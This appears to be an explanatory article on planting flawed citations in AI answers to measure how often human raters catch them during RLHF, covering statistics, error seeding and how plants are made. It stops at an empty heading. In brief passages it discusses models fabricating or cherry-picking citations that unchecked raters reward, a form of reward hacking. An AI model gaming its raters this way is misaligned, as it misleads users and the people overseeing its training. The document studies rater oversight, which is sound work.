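# Planting flawed citations to measure how often human raters catch them

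## What planted citations are and what they measure

Companies that train AI models pay people, called raters, to judge the models' answers, many of which include citations. Checking a citation takes time, and a rater can approve one without opening the source, or after a glance too quick to show that the source is about something else. Planted citations measure how often this happens. The people running the rating work mix citations that experts know to be flawed in with the ordinary answers, without telling raters which ones they are, and count how many the raters flag.

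No published study seems to have tracked how often raters catch planted citations over a training run. The evidence is indirect and comes from other kinds of planted errors and from natural flaws, meaning bad citations that came from a model or an author rather than being planted.

### How a rating turns into reward

It matters when raters miss a flawed citation because their ratings are used to train language models, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes RLHF in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

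The preferences usually come from comparisons: a rater sees answers A and B to one question and picks the better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard equation linking the pick to the reward $r$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The equation does not include the cited source. Suppose A and B make the same points, but A also cites a paper that does not exist. Suppose too that the raters never look the paper up, find A better sourced, and pick it 73% of the time. The fitted reward is then about 1 point higher for A than for B, the same gap that a real citation with equal appeal would produce.

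Training now shifts the policy toward answers like A, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If $\tau$ is the weight on that penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{1/\tau}$, or about seven when $\tau$ is 0.5. Real runs stop short of the optimum, but they move in that direction. If the raters had looked the paper up and marked A down, training would have shifted the policy away from answers like A.

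RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, as Lambert notes, and software now does some of the checking that human raters used to do. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a method for training research assistants, one part of the citation reward measures whether each cited label matches a snippet the model retrieved, and an AI judge separately rates whether the snippets support the claim. The matching test easily catches invented labels, but a human or an AI still has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

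### WebGPT and GopherCite

The practice of having people judge answers together with their sources goes back to two systems. One is OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web and collected quoted passages as references (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). Contractors made around 21,500 comparisons between answers, taking roughly ten minutes each. They judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, but were not required to do their own research. They could also annotate individual claims for support, but for most of the project this step was optional 90% of the time, and only the final verdict on the two answers was used to train the reward model. Nakano and colleagues noted that this procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. They also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations.

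DeepMind's GopherCite followed a few months later, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The model could only quote its sources word for word, so it could not invent quotations. Raters marked an answer as "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They could not see the page's address and were instructed not to use outside tools.

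A supporting quotation of this kind does not guarantee a true answer, as Menick and colleagues acknowledge. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters accepted that as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% of the same answers were truthful and informative. The source can also be wrong. A quotation can come from the one study that found an effect when several others failed to replicate it, or present one side of a dispute as settled. "Support" therefore needs a stricter meaning here than it had for GopherCite's raters. A source supports a claim when, read in context, it gives good reason to accept the claim.

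GopherCite's evaluation also included something close to a planted flaw. As a sanity check, the researchers paired correct answers with a random sentence from the relevant Wikipedia article, and raters accepted 3.5% of these pairs. Some of the articles were so short that the random sentence may have been relevant. Raters can evidently reject irrelevant evidence when it is shown to them, but that is the easiest version of the task. The result is weak evidence of how well they would catch a quotation that looks right but changes meaning when read in context.

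Outside such checks, people do seem to reward citations that don't support their claims, at least in some settings. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from members of the public comparing answers by AI models with web search. In a subset of about 800 conversations, an AI pipeline sorted the citations by whether they backed their claims. User preference was associated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) as with supporting ones (0.285). These flaws were not planted, and the result is a correlation, so it may partly reflect other features of heavily cited answers.

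In *SciArena* (2025), by contrast, researchers judging scientific answers favored supporting citations and marked down irrelevant or contradicting ones. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of those comparisons and found a preference for more varied sources but fewer citations overall. In a second, much smaller dataset, they found that raters penalized inline citations that did not match the reference list. Raters in both datasets had access to the sources. Since raters don't always approve of bad citations, a team that wants to know how its own raters treat them has to measure it.

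*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examines whether unchecked citations cause models to fabricate. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model only on surface features of citations, with no information on whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of post-trained models 86% of the time, mostly because they cited more. Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven," because the study never varied the reward during training, and models could produce the same pattern simply by following requests for sources.

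### Three flaws in one claim

Take an invented claim: *a twenty-minute nap improves adults' memory for new words*. An answer can attach a bad citation to it in three ways. (The papers below are invented too.)

A **fabricated citation** names a source that does not exist, such as "Lindqvist and Amadi, 2018", and the rater has to look up the source to catch it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even models with real search results fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. An invented quotation attributed to a real paper is also a fabrication, and to catch it the rater has to search the paper's text for the quoted words.

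A citation that gets details of a real paper wrong is a borderline case. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats such citations as a separate failure from references to papers that do not exist. The labelers for *CiteAudit* (2026) accepted formatting slips and missing page numbers, but counted a wrong author or an invalid venue as a hallucination. Researchers need to set a rule for these cases before the rating starts, or raters will get credit for catching fabrications when they flag typos.

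Now suppose the answer credits the nap finding to Ferreira's 2012 paper. The paper exists and is about naps, but the finding came from another team's experiment and Ferreira never reported it. This is a **misattributed citation**. A rater who only confirms that the paper exists will miss the error. To catch it, a rater has to notice that the finding isn't in the paper and then find where it came from. The error is easy to overlook because the claim may well be true.

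Finally, the answer might cite Osei's 2015 trial and correctly describe it as a trial of twenty-minute naps in adults. Osei wrote that napping improved recall of new words, but the participants were nurses at the end of a night shift, so the trial gives no reason to think that rested adults would benefit. This is a **non-supporting citation**, or mismatched citation. The title and the key sentence both look right, so the rater has to read the passage in context.

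Natural cases can be much cruder than Osei. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) contains an ophthalmology paper cited for a claim about COVID vaccine efficacy. A non-expert author read the titles and abstracts behind 50 citations, in a sample weighted toward suspicious ones, and marked 6 as the wrong paper. Two AI judges marked 11 and 18. They agreed with the human on most of the blatant cases but differed on the borderline ones, which no expert had yet settled. The true count of natural flaws is often uncertain like this, but when a flaw is planted, somebody knows the answer before the rater starts.

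### One planted item, from making to score

The Osei citation can serve as the planted item. An editor takes an answer with a sound citation for the nap claim, replaces that citation with Osei, and has an expert check the trial to confirm that it doesn't support the claim. The editor records where the flaw is and what is wrong with it. The item then enters the queue looking like every other item. The queue also includes clean controls, which are items whose citations experts have verified, because a rater who flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

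The rater reads the question and the answer, may open the source, and marks the citation as sound or flawed, with a reason if flawed. If she approves it, the item counts as missed. If she flags it because the participants had been awake all night, she has caught the flaw. She might also flag it because 2015 seems too old or because she believes the paper does not exist. The citation then loses her approval, which is what matters for the reward, but she has not seen the flaw and would probably approve a similar citation with a later date. Flags given for the wrong reason therefore need to be counted separately.

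Suppose raters flag 27 of 40 planted citations, 22 for the right reason and 5 for a wrong one. They also flag 6 of 40 sound citations in the clean controls, a false-alarm rate of 15%. The detection rate, the share of flawed citations that raters flag as flawed, is 67.5%, but raters flagged only 55% for the right reason. The wrong-reason flags (5 in 40) are about as common as the false alarms (6 in 40), which is roughly what we would expect if these raters flag some citations for poor reasons regardless of the citations' quality.

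Scoring raters' reasons too finely would be a mistake. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two trained annotators checked scientific claims against the same candidate evidence, which had no planted flaws. In the 215 cases where both judged the evidence insufficient, they chose the same category of insufficiency only 54.9% of the time. It is probably enough to check whether the rater identified the right citation and roughly the right defect.

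An explicit flag is also better than inferring detection from which answer the rater preferred, since she may prefer the unflawed answer for its prose. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which concerns planted flaws in machine learning experiments rather than citations, human reviewers see the original and tampered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. They know that one has a flaw, and a guess is right half the time, so their choices are a much weaker measure of what a rater notices unprompted than flags in an ordinary queue. Only after choosing do they see the flaw and judge whether it was fair and consequential, which is a useful check on the planted item itself.

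### Why agreement between raters is not enough

Most rating projects already track quality through agreement. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. GopherCite admitted raters to its main pool only if they matched the researchers' judgments at least 85% of the time. Agreement at these levels does not necessarily mean that raters are catching the bad citations.

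*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) explains that agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, meaning that the measurement repeats. Validity, meaning that the measurement is correct, is a separate matter, because annotators can agree by all applying the same flawed assumption. For example, two raters agree perfectly if they both approve the Osei citation without reading it.

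Agreement between raters can rise as they catch fewer flawed citations. Suppose two raters each independently catch 30% of flawed citations. They give the same verdict on a flawed citation 58% of the time, because both catch it in 9% of cases and both miss it in 49%. If they check less carefully and each catches only 10%, their agreement rises to 82%. A majority vote among three raters who each catch 30% catches only about 22%, fewer than one rater alone. Real raters also tend to miss the same difficult items, which pushes agreement on flawed citations even higher.

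Raters' agreement with the researchers is useful only if the researchers checked more than the raters did. If both see only the quotation on the screen, one taken out of context can fool both. A planted citation avoids this problem because the person who made it has compared it with the source.

Planting errors can also show differences between raters that an average hides. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), researchers added false error marks to the annotations that raters were to revise in a translation-rating task. On average, raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them unchanged.

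## What a detection rate can and cannot tell you

Suppose 40 raters each receive ten planted citations over a month and together catch 260 of the 400, for an estimated detection rate of 65%. A different set of 400 planted citations would have given a somewhat different count, so the estimate needs an uncertainty interval.

A Wilson interval suits a proportion like this one. With $n$ plants, an observed rate $\hat{D}$, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

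$$\frac{\hat{D} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{D}(1-\hat{D})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

If raters catch 260 of 400 planted citations, the 95% Wilson interval for the detection rate is about 60% to 70%. The simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives almost the same answer but is unreliable when the sample is small or raters catch nearly every plant. If raters catch 20 of 20 plants, the simpler interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

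With very few planted citations, even a good confidence interval is too wide to be much use. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the AI judge built into a food-ordering chatbot with thorough human review. In one batch, the judge caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had found, a rate of 22% with a Wilson interval of 6% to 55%. Those problems occurred naturally in conversations, but the interval would be the same if raters caught 2 of 9 planted citations.

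### Clustering and sample size

The Wilson formula treats the 400 plants as independent tests. They aren't, because a careful rater catches most of her ten and a hurried one misses most of his. The within-rater correlation $\rho$ measures how much this matters. It is zero if all raters are equally good, and one if each rater catches either everything or nothing. With $m$ plants per rater, the variance of the detection rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

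$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.11, the design effect for ten plants per rater is 1.99. The 400 plants then carry about as much information as 201 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 58% to 71%. A correlation of 0.11 means that individual raters' true detection rates vary around 65% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which seems quite plausible for a mixed pool. A team that only wants the pool's average should therefore spread its plants over more raters. With 200 raters and two plants each, the design effect is 1.11.

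Another way to handle clustering is to resample whole clusters and see how much the estimate changes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific reviews, resamples its 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's data together. A rating team would resample raters, keeping each rater's planted citations together. The team should also watch for clustering by item, since 400 verdicts on 20 distinct planted citations mostly provide information about those 20.

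Now suppose the team wants to know whether detection has fallen from 65% to 55% between two periods. For an 80% chance of noticing a drop of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent plants needed in each period is about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.65 \times 0.35 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{0.10^2} \approx 370$$

The design effect roughly doubles that number to 740, though comparing each rater with her own earlier record can reduce it somewhat. Detecting a drop of five points would take about four times as many planted citations as detecting a drop of ten.

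Judging individual raters is harder still. If a rater catches six of ten plants, the 95% Wilson interval for that rater's detection rate is 31% to 83%, so ten plants are a poor basis for ranking raters.

### Why false alarms count too

Sound citations included as controls reveal whether a rater is flagging everything. They also show when a rater's detection rate has risen only because she flags more readily, without getting better at telling flawed citations from sound ones.

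Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separates these two things. In its simplest form, every citation arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater, and she flags it if the suspicion passes her decision threshold. Suspicion varies from citation to citation along a bell curve, and the curve for flawed citations sits higher than the curve for sound ones. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, $d'$. If $D$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

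$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(D) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Raters with 65% detection and 5% false alarms have a $d'$ of about 2.0. Suppose a manager tells them to be more suspicious, and their false-alarm rate rises to 15%. With the same $d'$, their detection rate rises to 84%. If the manager instead complains about false alarms until the false-alarm rate drops to 1%, detection falls to 38%. The raters are equally good at reading sources in all three cases.

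The raters in the nap example flagged 67.5% of the planted citations and 15% of the sound ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5. Their detection rate was slightly higher than 65%, but they were worse at telling flawed citations from sound ones. That is only the best guess, because 6 false alarms among 40 sound citations are compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 7% to 29%. A study therefore needs enough sound citations as well as enough planted ones.

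I would not lean heavily on the exact value of $d'$

 here, because checking a citation may not fit the bell curves well. A rater who opens the source learns a lot, and one who doesn't learns almost nothing, so suspicion probably comes in two lumps. Reporting the detection rate and the false-alarm rate side by side is safer. (Epidemiologists use "sensitivity" for the detection rate itself, and "specificity" for one minus the false-alarm rate.)

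### Estimating what got through

The numbers so far describe planted citations. A team usually cares more about how many of the citations that raters approved in ordinary answers are flawed. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method for working this out, which they developed for medical tests that sometimes give the wrong result. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in a few lines.

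Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of ordinary citations that are flawed. Raters flag a share $D$ of the flawed ones and a share $F$ of the sound ones, so the overall flag rate is

$$f = D\pi + F(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f - F}{D - F}$$

Suppose raters flag 12% of ordinary citations, with 5% false alarms and 65% detection. The prevalence is then 0.07 / 0.60, or about 11.7%. Out of 10,000 citations, about 1,167 are flawed. Raters caught about 758 of those and wrongly flagged about 442 sound ones, which accounts for the 1,200 flags. They approved the remaining 408 or so flawed citations along with the sound ones, so about 4.6% of the 8,800 approved citations are flawed. In general the flawed share of approved citations is

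$$\frac{\pi(1-D)}{1-f}$$

This is one minus the negative predictive value, a medical term that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the chance that a person who tests negative is really healthy.

The corrected prevalence is less certain than it looks, because errors in any of the three rates affect it. Edwards and colleagues apply the method to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data barely constrain the answer. Most of the uncertainty comes from the test's false-alarm rate, which was estimated from a single false positive among 32 people without HIV.

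The citation example has the same weakness in a milder form. With 400 plants and 400 clean controls, all independent, the standard error on the 11.7% is about 1.8 points, and the clean controls account for more than four-fifths of the variance. Most citations in the queue are sound, so a small error in estimating how often raters flag sound ones changes the result a lot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an allocation rule for AI judges that would give this team roughly one plant for every three clean controls, but that split is poor if the main aim is to measure detection itself.

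The correction can also fail. If the flag rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the estimated prevalence is negative. This can happen by chance when flaws are rare, or because something about the clean controls makes raters more suspicious of them than of ordinary citations. When the detection rate is barely higher than the false-alarm rate, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the rates become large errors in the estimate. When raters approve everything, there is nothing to correct. For example, Zhang and colleagues' automated check of their chatbot passed all 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

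### If natural flaws are harder to catch

These estimates assume that raters catch natural flaws as often as planted ones. Suppose they catch 65% of the planted flaws but only 35% of the natural ones. The flag rate would still be 12% and the false-alarm rate still 5%, so you couldn't detect the difference from the raters' flags. But the prevalence would be 0.07 / 0.30, or about 23%, and about 17% of approved citations would be flawed instead of 4.6%.

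Lee and colleagues show that the correction doesn't require flaws to be equally common in the test items and the ordinary ones. A team can plant far more flaws than occur naturally, as long as the error rates stay the same. (They may not, since people searching for rare targets tend to miss more of them.)

Using the wrong detection rate is especially likely to distort comparisons over a training run. Suppose the flag rate falls from 12% to 10% between two versions of the policy, and the team assumes 65% detection and a 5% false-flag rate for both. The prevalence of flaws seems to have fallen from 11.7% to 8.3%. But if the newer version's flaws are subtler and raters catch only 35% of them, prevalence has risen to 16.7%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with AI judges grading biology questions. The judges were much better at telling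 right answers from wrong ones for one model than for another. Applying the same correction to both made the more accurate model look worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value.

### Mills's error seeding

Software engineers met this problem in the 1970s. Harlan Mills proposed in 1972 that a team could estimate how many errors a program contained by inserting known errors and seeing how many of them the testers found. NBS, the US National Bureau of Standards, gives his formula in a guide to software testing:

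$$E = \frac{I S}{K}$$

Here $S$ is the number of seeded errors, $K$ the number of those the testers found, $I$ the number of original errors they found, and $E$ the estimated total number of original errors. If experts removed the false alarms from the 1,200 flags in the example above, 758 natural flaws would remain. Mills's formula then gives 758 × 400 / 260, or about 1,166, which matches the Rogan-Gladen answer up to rounding. Mills's formula doesn't need the false-alarm rate because the experts have already confirmed each flaw by hand.

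Mills also gave a confidence level for the case where testers find all $S$ seeded errors. If they have found no more than $E$ original errors, the confidence that the program had at most $E$ is $S/(S+E+1)$. So testers who find all 99 seeded errors and nothing else can be 99% confident that the program had no original errors. This conclusion depends entirely on the original errors being as easy to find as the seeded ones.

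*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, uses a fish count to explain how a detection rate can mislead. Wildlife officers tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. If anglers later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The officers can't use the same tagged chub to count trout unless trout are just as easy to catch. Likewise, the detection rate for seeded errors applies to real errors only if real errors are just as easy to catch.

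Experiments have given mixed results on whether seeded software errors are as hard to find as real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test with 408 programs, each containing one seeded error. Seeded and original errors were about equally hard to find overall, but errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty. Seeded errors occasionally corrected original ones.

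Planted citations can also be too hard to catch. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared how often software tests caught real faults, faults written by hand, and faults made by small automatic changes to the code. In the one program with real faults, tests caught about 77% of those and 75% of the automatic ones. In seven other programs, the detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for handwritten faults than for automatic ones. Much of this gap may come from selection, because the people who made the handwritten set had thrown out 38% of their candidates as too easy and 18% as too hard. A team that keeps only "interesting" planted citations would bias its detection rate downward in the same way.

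It is also not enough for plants to look realistic. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing* reports that faults that looked alike in the code did not necessarily behave alike. Seeded faults reproduced the behavior of about 10% to 76% of real faults, depending on the seeding tool.

Research on automated detectors of AI errors is closer to the subject, and its results are also mixed. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that results on artificial errors do not necessarily carry over to natural ones. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), detectors that compare the meanings of texts easily caught errors made by swapping answers between questions, but failed on errors that models had produced themselves, which stayed on topic and sounded right. A planted citation to a random paper would probably be too easy to catch for the same reason.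 But *HalluPeer* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on planted errors in peer reviews caught all 20 natural errors in a separate set, with a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Twenty errors is a small sample, and human raters may not behave like any of these detectors.

### Reporting by flaw type

One avoidable source of error is a mismatch in the mix of flaws. Fabricated citations are easy to plant, so a team may plant too many of them. Suppose the 400 plants break down like this, and experts have checked a random sample of ordinary citations to find the natural mix:

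| Flaw type | Planted | Caught | Detection rate | Share of natural flaws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated | 200 | 170 | 85% | 20% |
| Misattributed | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20% |
| Non-supporting | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60% |

The overall rate is still 65%, but half the plants are of the easiest type. Weighting each type by its share of natural flaws gives

$$0.2 \times 85\% + 0.2 \times 50\% + 0.6 \times 40\% = 51\%$$

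If the detection rate is 51%, the estimated prevalence of flawed citations rises from 11.7% to about 15%, and the flawed share of approved citations rises from 4.6% to about 8.5%. Engineers have long used a similar method to test fault-tolerant computers. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* (Cukier, Arlat and Powell, 1998) divides the possible faults into classes and bases its estimates on samples from within them.

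The natural mix has to come from experts, because raters' own flags overrepresent the types of flaw they catch more often. In this example, fabricated citations are 20% of natural flaws but 33% of the natural flaws that raters catch. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. The 51% depends heavily on only 100 non-supporting plants. Its standard error is about 3.1 points, compared with 2.4 for the original 65%, before allowing for clustering. A team that knows the mix in advance should plant more of the common types.

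Separate rates are useful even without reweighting, since an average can hide a type that raters almost never catch. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues studied did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, and worst on problems that required comparing several turns of the conversation. It often detected these multi-turn problems, but its scoring form had no category for them. It filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice," and none caused a conversation to fail. A rating form with no place to report a misattributed citation could likewise produce a low detection rate even if raters noticed the error.

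Reweighting cannot correct for differences between planted and natural flaws of the same type. If the planted non-supporting citations are cruder than the natural ones, raters might catch 40% of the planted ones but only 13% of the natural ones. The true overall detection rate would then be 35% instead of 51%, and about 17% of approved citations would be flawed. Finer categories help only if the team knows which features make a flaw hard to catch and can recognize those features in both planted and natural flaws.

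The most direct check is to have experts verify a random sample of the ordinary citations that raters approved. In a sample of 200, they would expect to find about 9 flawed citations if 4.6% are flawed and about 34 if 17% are, which is enough of a difference to tell the two cases apart. Measuring detection this way routinely would be expensive, because at a prevalence of 11.7% the experts would have to check about 3,400 ordinary citations to find 400 natural flaws. Planted flaws are a much cheaper way to track detection frequently, but an occasional expert check is needed to find out whether raters catch natural flaws at a similar rate to planted ones.

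## How planted citations are made, checked and placed in the queue

A planted citation has to be definitely flawed and also look like everything else in the queue. These aims conflict because a crude flaw is easy to confirm but unlike many flaws that occur naturally, while experts may disagree about whether a subtle one is a flaw.

### Choosing what to alter

The team starts with a random sample of answers that the current policy wrote for the ordinary queue. Answers from an older version, or from a human writer, might stand out by their style. (The style keeps changing during training, so the team has to keep making new plants.)

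An editor then picks one citation in each answer. The citation should support an important claim, since overlooking a bad citation on an aside matters little. The claim should also make a single point. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which describes an automatic citation checker, notes that a citing sentence can combine several propositions, including some that the source isn't expected to support. If the editor replaces the source in such a sentence, the experts may disagree about whether the new source supports it.

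The other citations in the answer also need checking. If one is already bad, a rater may flag it instead of the planted one and be marked down for a miss. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in machine learning papers to see whether AI models could find them. They used papers that had passed peer review at a major conference, partly so that models would not find a genuine mistake instead. AI answers have not been peer reviewed, so experts have to check their citations.

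Raters' access to the source also matters. In *BibAgent*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 6,350 planted miscitations and tested AI models on them. Given the full text of the cited paper, GPT-5 reached the right verdict for the right reason 92% of the time, counting the best of three tries. When the paper was behind a paywall and GPT-5 had to search the web instead, the rate was 36%, even though that test left out the subtler flaws. A planted citation to a paywalled source would mostly measure whether the rater has access to it. If ordinary answers often cite such sources, some planted citations should too, but the team should report those results separately.

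### Ways of making the flaw

The easiest method is to swap sources between two answers. If the nap claim receives a paper from an answer about tax law, the "flawed" label is almost certainly correct, but anyone who reads the title is almost sure to notice the swap. Swapping sources between two answers about naps is more realistic, but the second paper may also support the claim, so an expert has to read it to check.

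The editor can instead keep the source and change the claim. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) altered about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, mostly in this way. Their 19 kinds of edit include wrong dates, reversed causes and inflated numbers. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The label is easy to confirm from the textbook, but a rater who remembers calculus can catch the error without opening the book, so the item tests knowledge as much as checking.

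Whoever alters the citations can choose facts that raters are unlikely to know, so that raters are more likely to check the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, planted wrong answers about articles on threatened animals, expecting that participants would not know the details and would have to consult the text. Li and colleagues similarly used a paper only if none of their AI models could answer any of ten detailed questions about it from its title and other publication details.

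A language model can invent a reference in a few seconds, and a search can usually confirm that the source does not exist. However, many natural fabrications are citations of real works with some details wrong. *CiteAnchor* (2026) traced 252 of the 423 real-world citations that *CiteAudit* had labeled fake to a real work. The other 171, or 40%, could not be traced to a unique real work. The citations came from scholarly manuscripts, and the mix in a policy's answers may differ, but a team that plants only pure inventions is probably leaving out a common kind of error.

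Finally, experts can collect bad citations that the policy produced on its own and put them back in the queue for raters who have not seen them. These flaws are natural, so nobody has to imitate one. But finding them takes a lot of expert time, because most of the citations that experts check will be sound. The labels are also less certain, since there is no original version to compare with. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) avoided much of this work by using 957 citations that the chairs of two conferences had already ruled on, but most rating teams have no such collection.

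| Method | Cost | Realism | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap sources between unrelated answers | Very low | Low | Very high |
| Swap sources between related answers | Moderate, since experts must read the source | High | Moderate |
| Change the claim and keep the source | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Invent a reference | Low | Moderate | High |
| Reuse natural flaws that experts found | High | Very high | Moderate |

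A sensible compromise is to make most plants with the methods that take less work and include a smaller set of reused natural flaws. If raters catch far fewer of the natural flaws, the other plants are too easy.

### Three levels of severity

*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) sorts bad citations in student dissertations into three levels by how hard they are to detect.

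- **Level 1** covers sources that do not exist. A search for the title or the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) is usually enough to catch them.
- **Level 2** covers real references with some false details, such as the wrong authors or year. The checker has to compare each detail with a reliable record.
- **Level 3** covers accurate references to real papers that do not back the claim. The checker has to read the paper.

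Misattributed and non-supporting citations both belong to Level 3. So do invented quotations from real papers, even though they are fabrications.

Ali and Elawady tried their method on 100 citations from student dissertations, including ten planted at Level 1 and ten at Level 2. The checkers were AI chatbots, not human raters. Claude caught all ten Level 1 plants and Gemini caught nine, missing an invented title that closely resembled a real one. Claude also caught several at Level 2. The pilot had no Level 3 plants, so it can't show whether Level 3 is the hardest.

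Level 3 is probably the hardest for a hurried rater, but the levels describe the work a proper check takes, and raters often catch flaws without one. For example, the tax paper cited for the nap claim is at Level 3, but a rater can spot the flaw from the paper's title. AI judges that have the source text also do well at this level. Leung and colleagues found that their eight judges rejected about 86% of even the subtlest altered claims.

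Level 3 is broad enough to need subdividing. Li and colleagues separate sources that are no longer valid evidence (a retracted paper, for example), distorted content, findings applied to the wrong population or setting, and overstated evidence. The Osei trial is an example of the wrong population, because it studied nurses coming off a night shift. When a citation has several defects, Li and colleagues classify it by the first one a checker would meet, starting with whether the source can be found. A similar rule would help a rating team report detection by flaw type.

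### Confirming that the flaw is real

At least two experts who did not make the change should then independently read the source and decide whether the citation is flawed and whether the flaw matters. Naboulsi, whose study relied on one person's hand labels, acknowledges that hiding the AI judge's verdict from that person did not make up for the lack of a second annotator.

Some disagreement is normal. In *VeriTrail* (2025), five annotators judged whether articles supported claims that had no planted flaws. Their agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.68 for claims that no annotator reported being unsure about. Unlike people studying natural flaws, a team planting flaws can discard the items that leave its experts unsure.

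AI models can do a first pass, but experts are still needed. Six models helped to label Leung and colleagues' citations, and they were not unanimous on 378 of 1,248 decisions. On the disputed questions of factual support, the best model matched the human reviewer's final label only 67% of the time.

*FLAWS*, a study of planted errors other than flawed citations, shows how much filtering such errors can need. An AI model listed a paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine each one. Fresh copies of the model discarded errors that were invalid or too easy. The model then searched each altered paper, and Xi and colleagues threw out every error it found. After all the steps, 468 of GPT-5's 9,154 errors (5%) and 1,287 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025 (32%) remained. The final benchmark has 713 errors, one for each altered paper.

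Human checks of a sample found that 57 of 59 GPT-5 errors and 53 of 59 Gemini errors were valid. Two annotators independently checked 29 of these papers and always agreed about validity. They agreed somewhat less about whether a model's answer had located the error, with an alpha of 0.73. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested in 2025, located 39.1% of the errors when allowed ten guesses and 9% when allowed one. These scores are low partly because the filter kept errors that a model had missed. Researchers have used a similar approach to plant bugs in code. If a rating team did the same with citations, its detection rate would be a poor measure of how often raters catch ordinary flaws.

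*Tampered ML* keeps the change small in a different way. An AI model first plans one flaw in an experiment, then edits the description to introduce it, typically changing only 2% of the text. Further checks confirm that the edit contradicts the original paper, that it would change the experiment, that a reader could detect the flaw from the description alone, and that no odd wording reveals it. All four checks also apply to citations, except that a rater may need to open the source to detect the flaw.

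Human validators reviewed 210 items and accepted 166 as clearly flawed. Hard items were overrepresented in this sample, and after adjusting for that, the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark's 1,858 items are valid. Validators accepted hard items less often. They accepted 82 of the 88 items that at least two of three strong AI models had solved, but only 52 of the 79 that all three had missed. In most rejected items, the edit had changed the experiment without clearly making it worse. The best models picked the sound design in both presentation orders about 78% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

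A planted citation that almost every good rater approves may have a very subtle flaw, or it may have no flaw. Selecting difficult plants brings in both kinds, so the hardest plants need the most checking by experts.

### Removing give-aways

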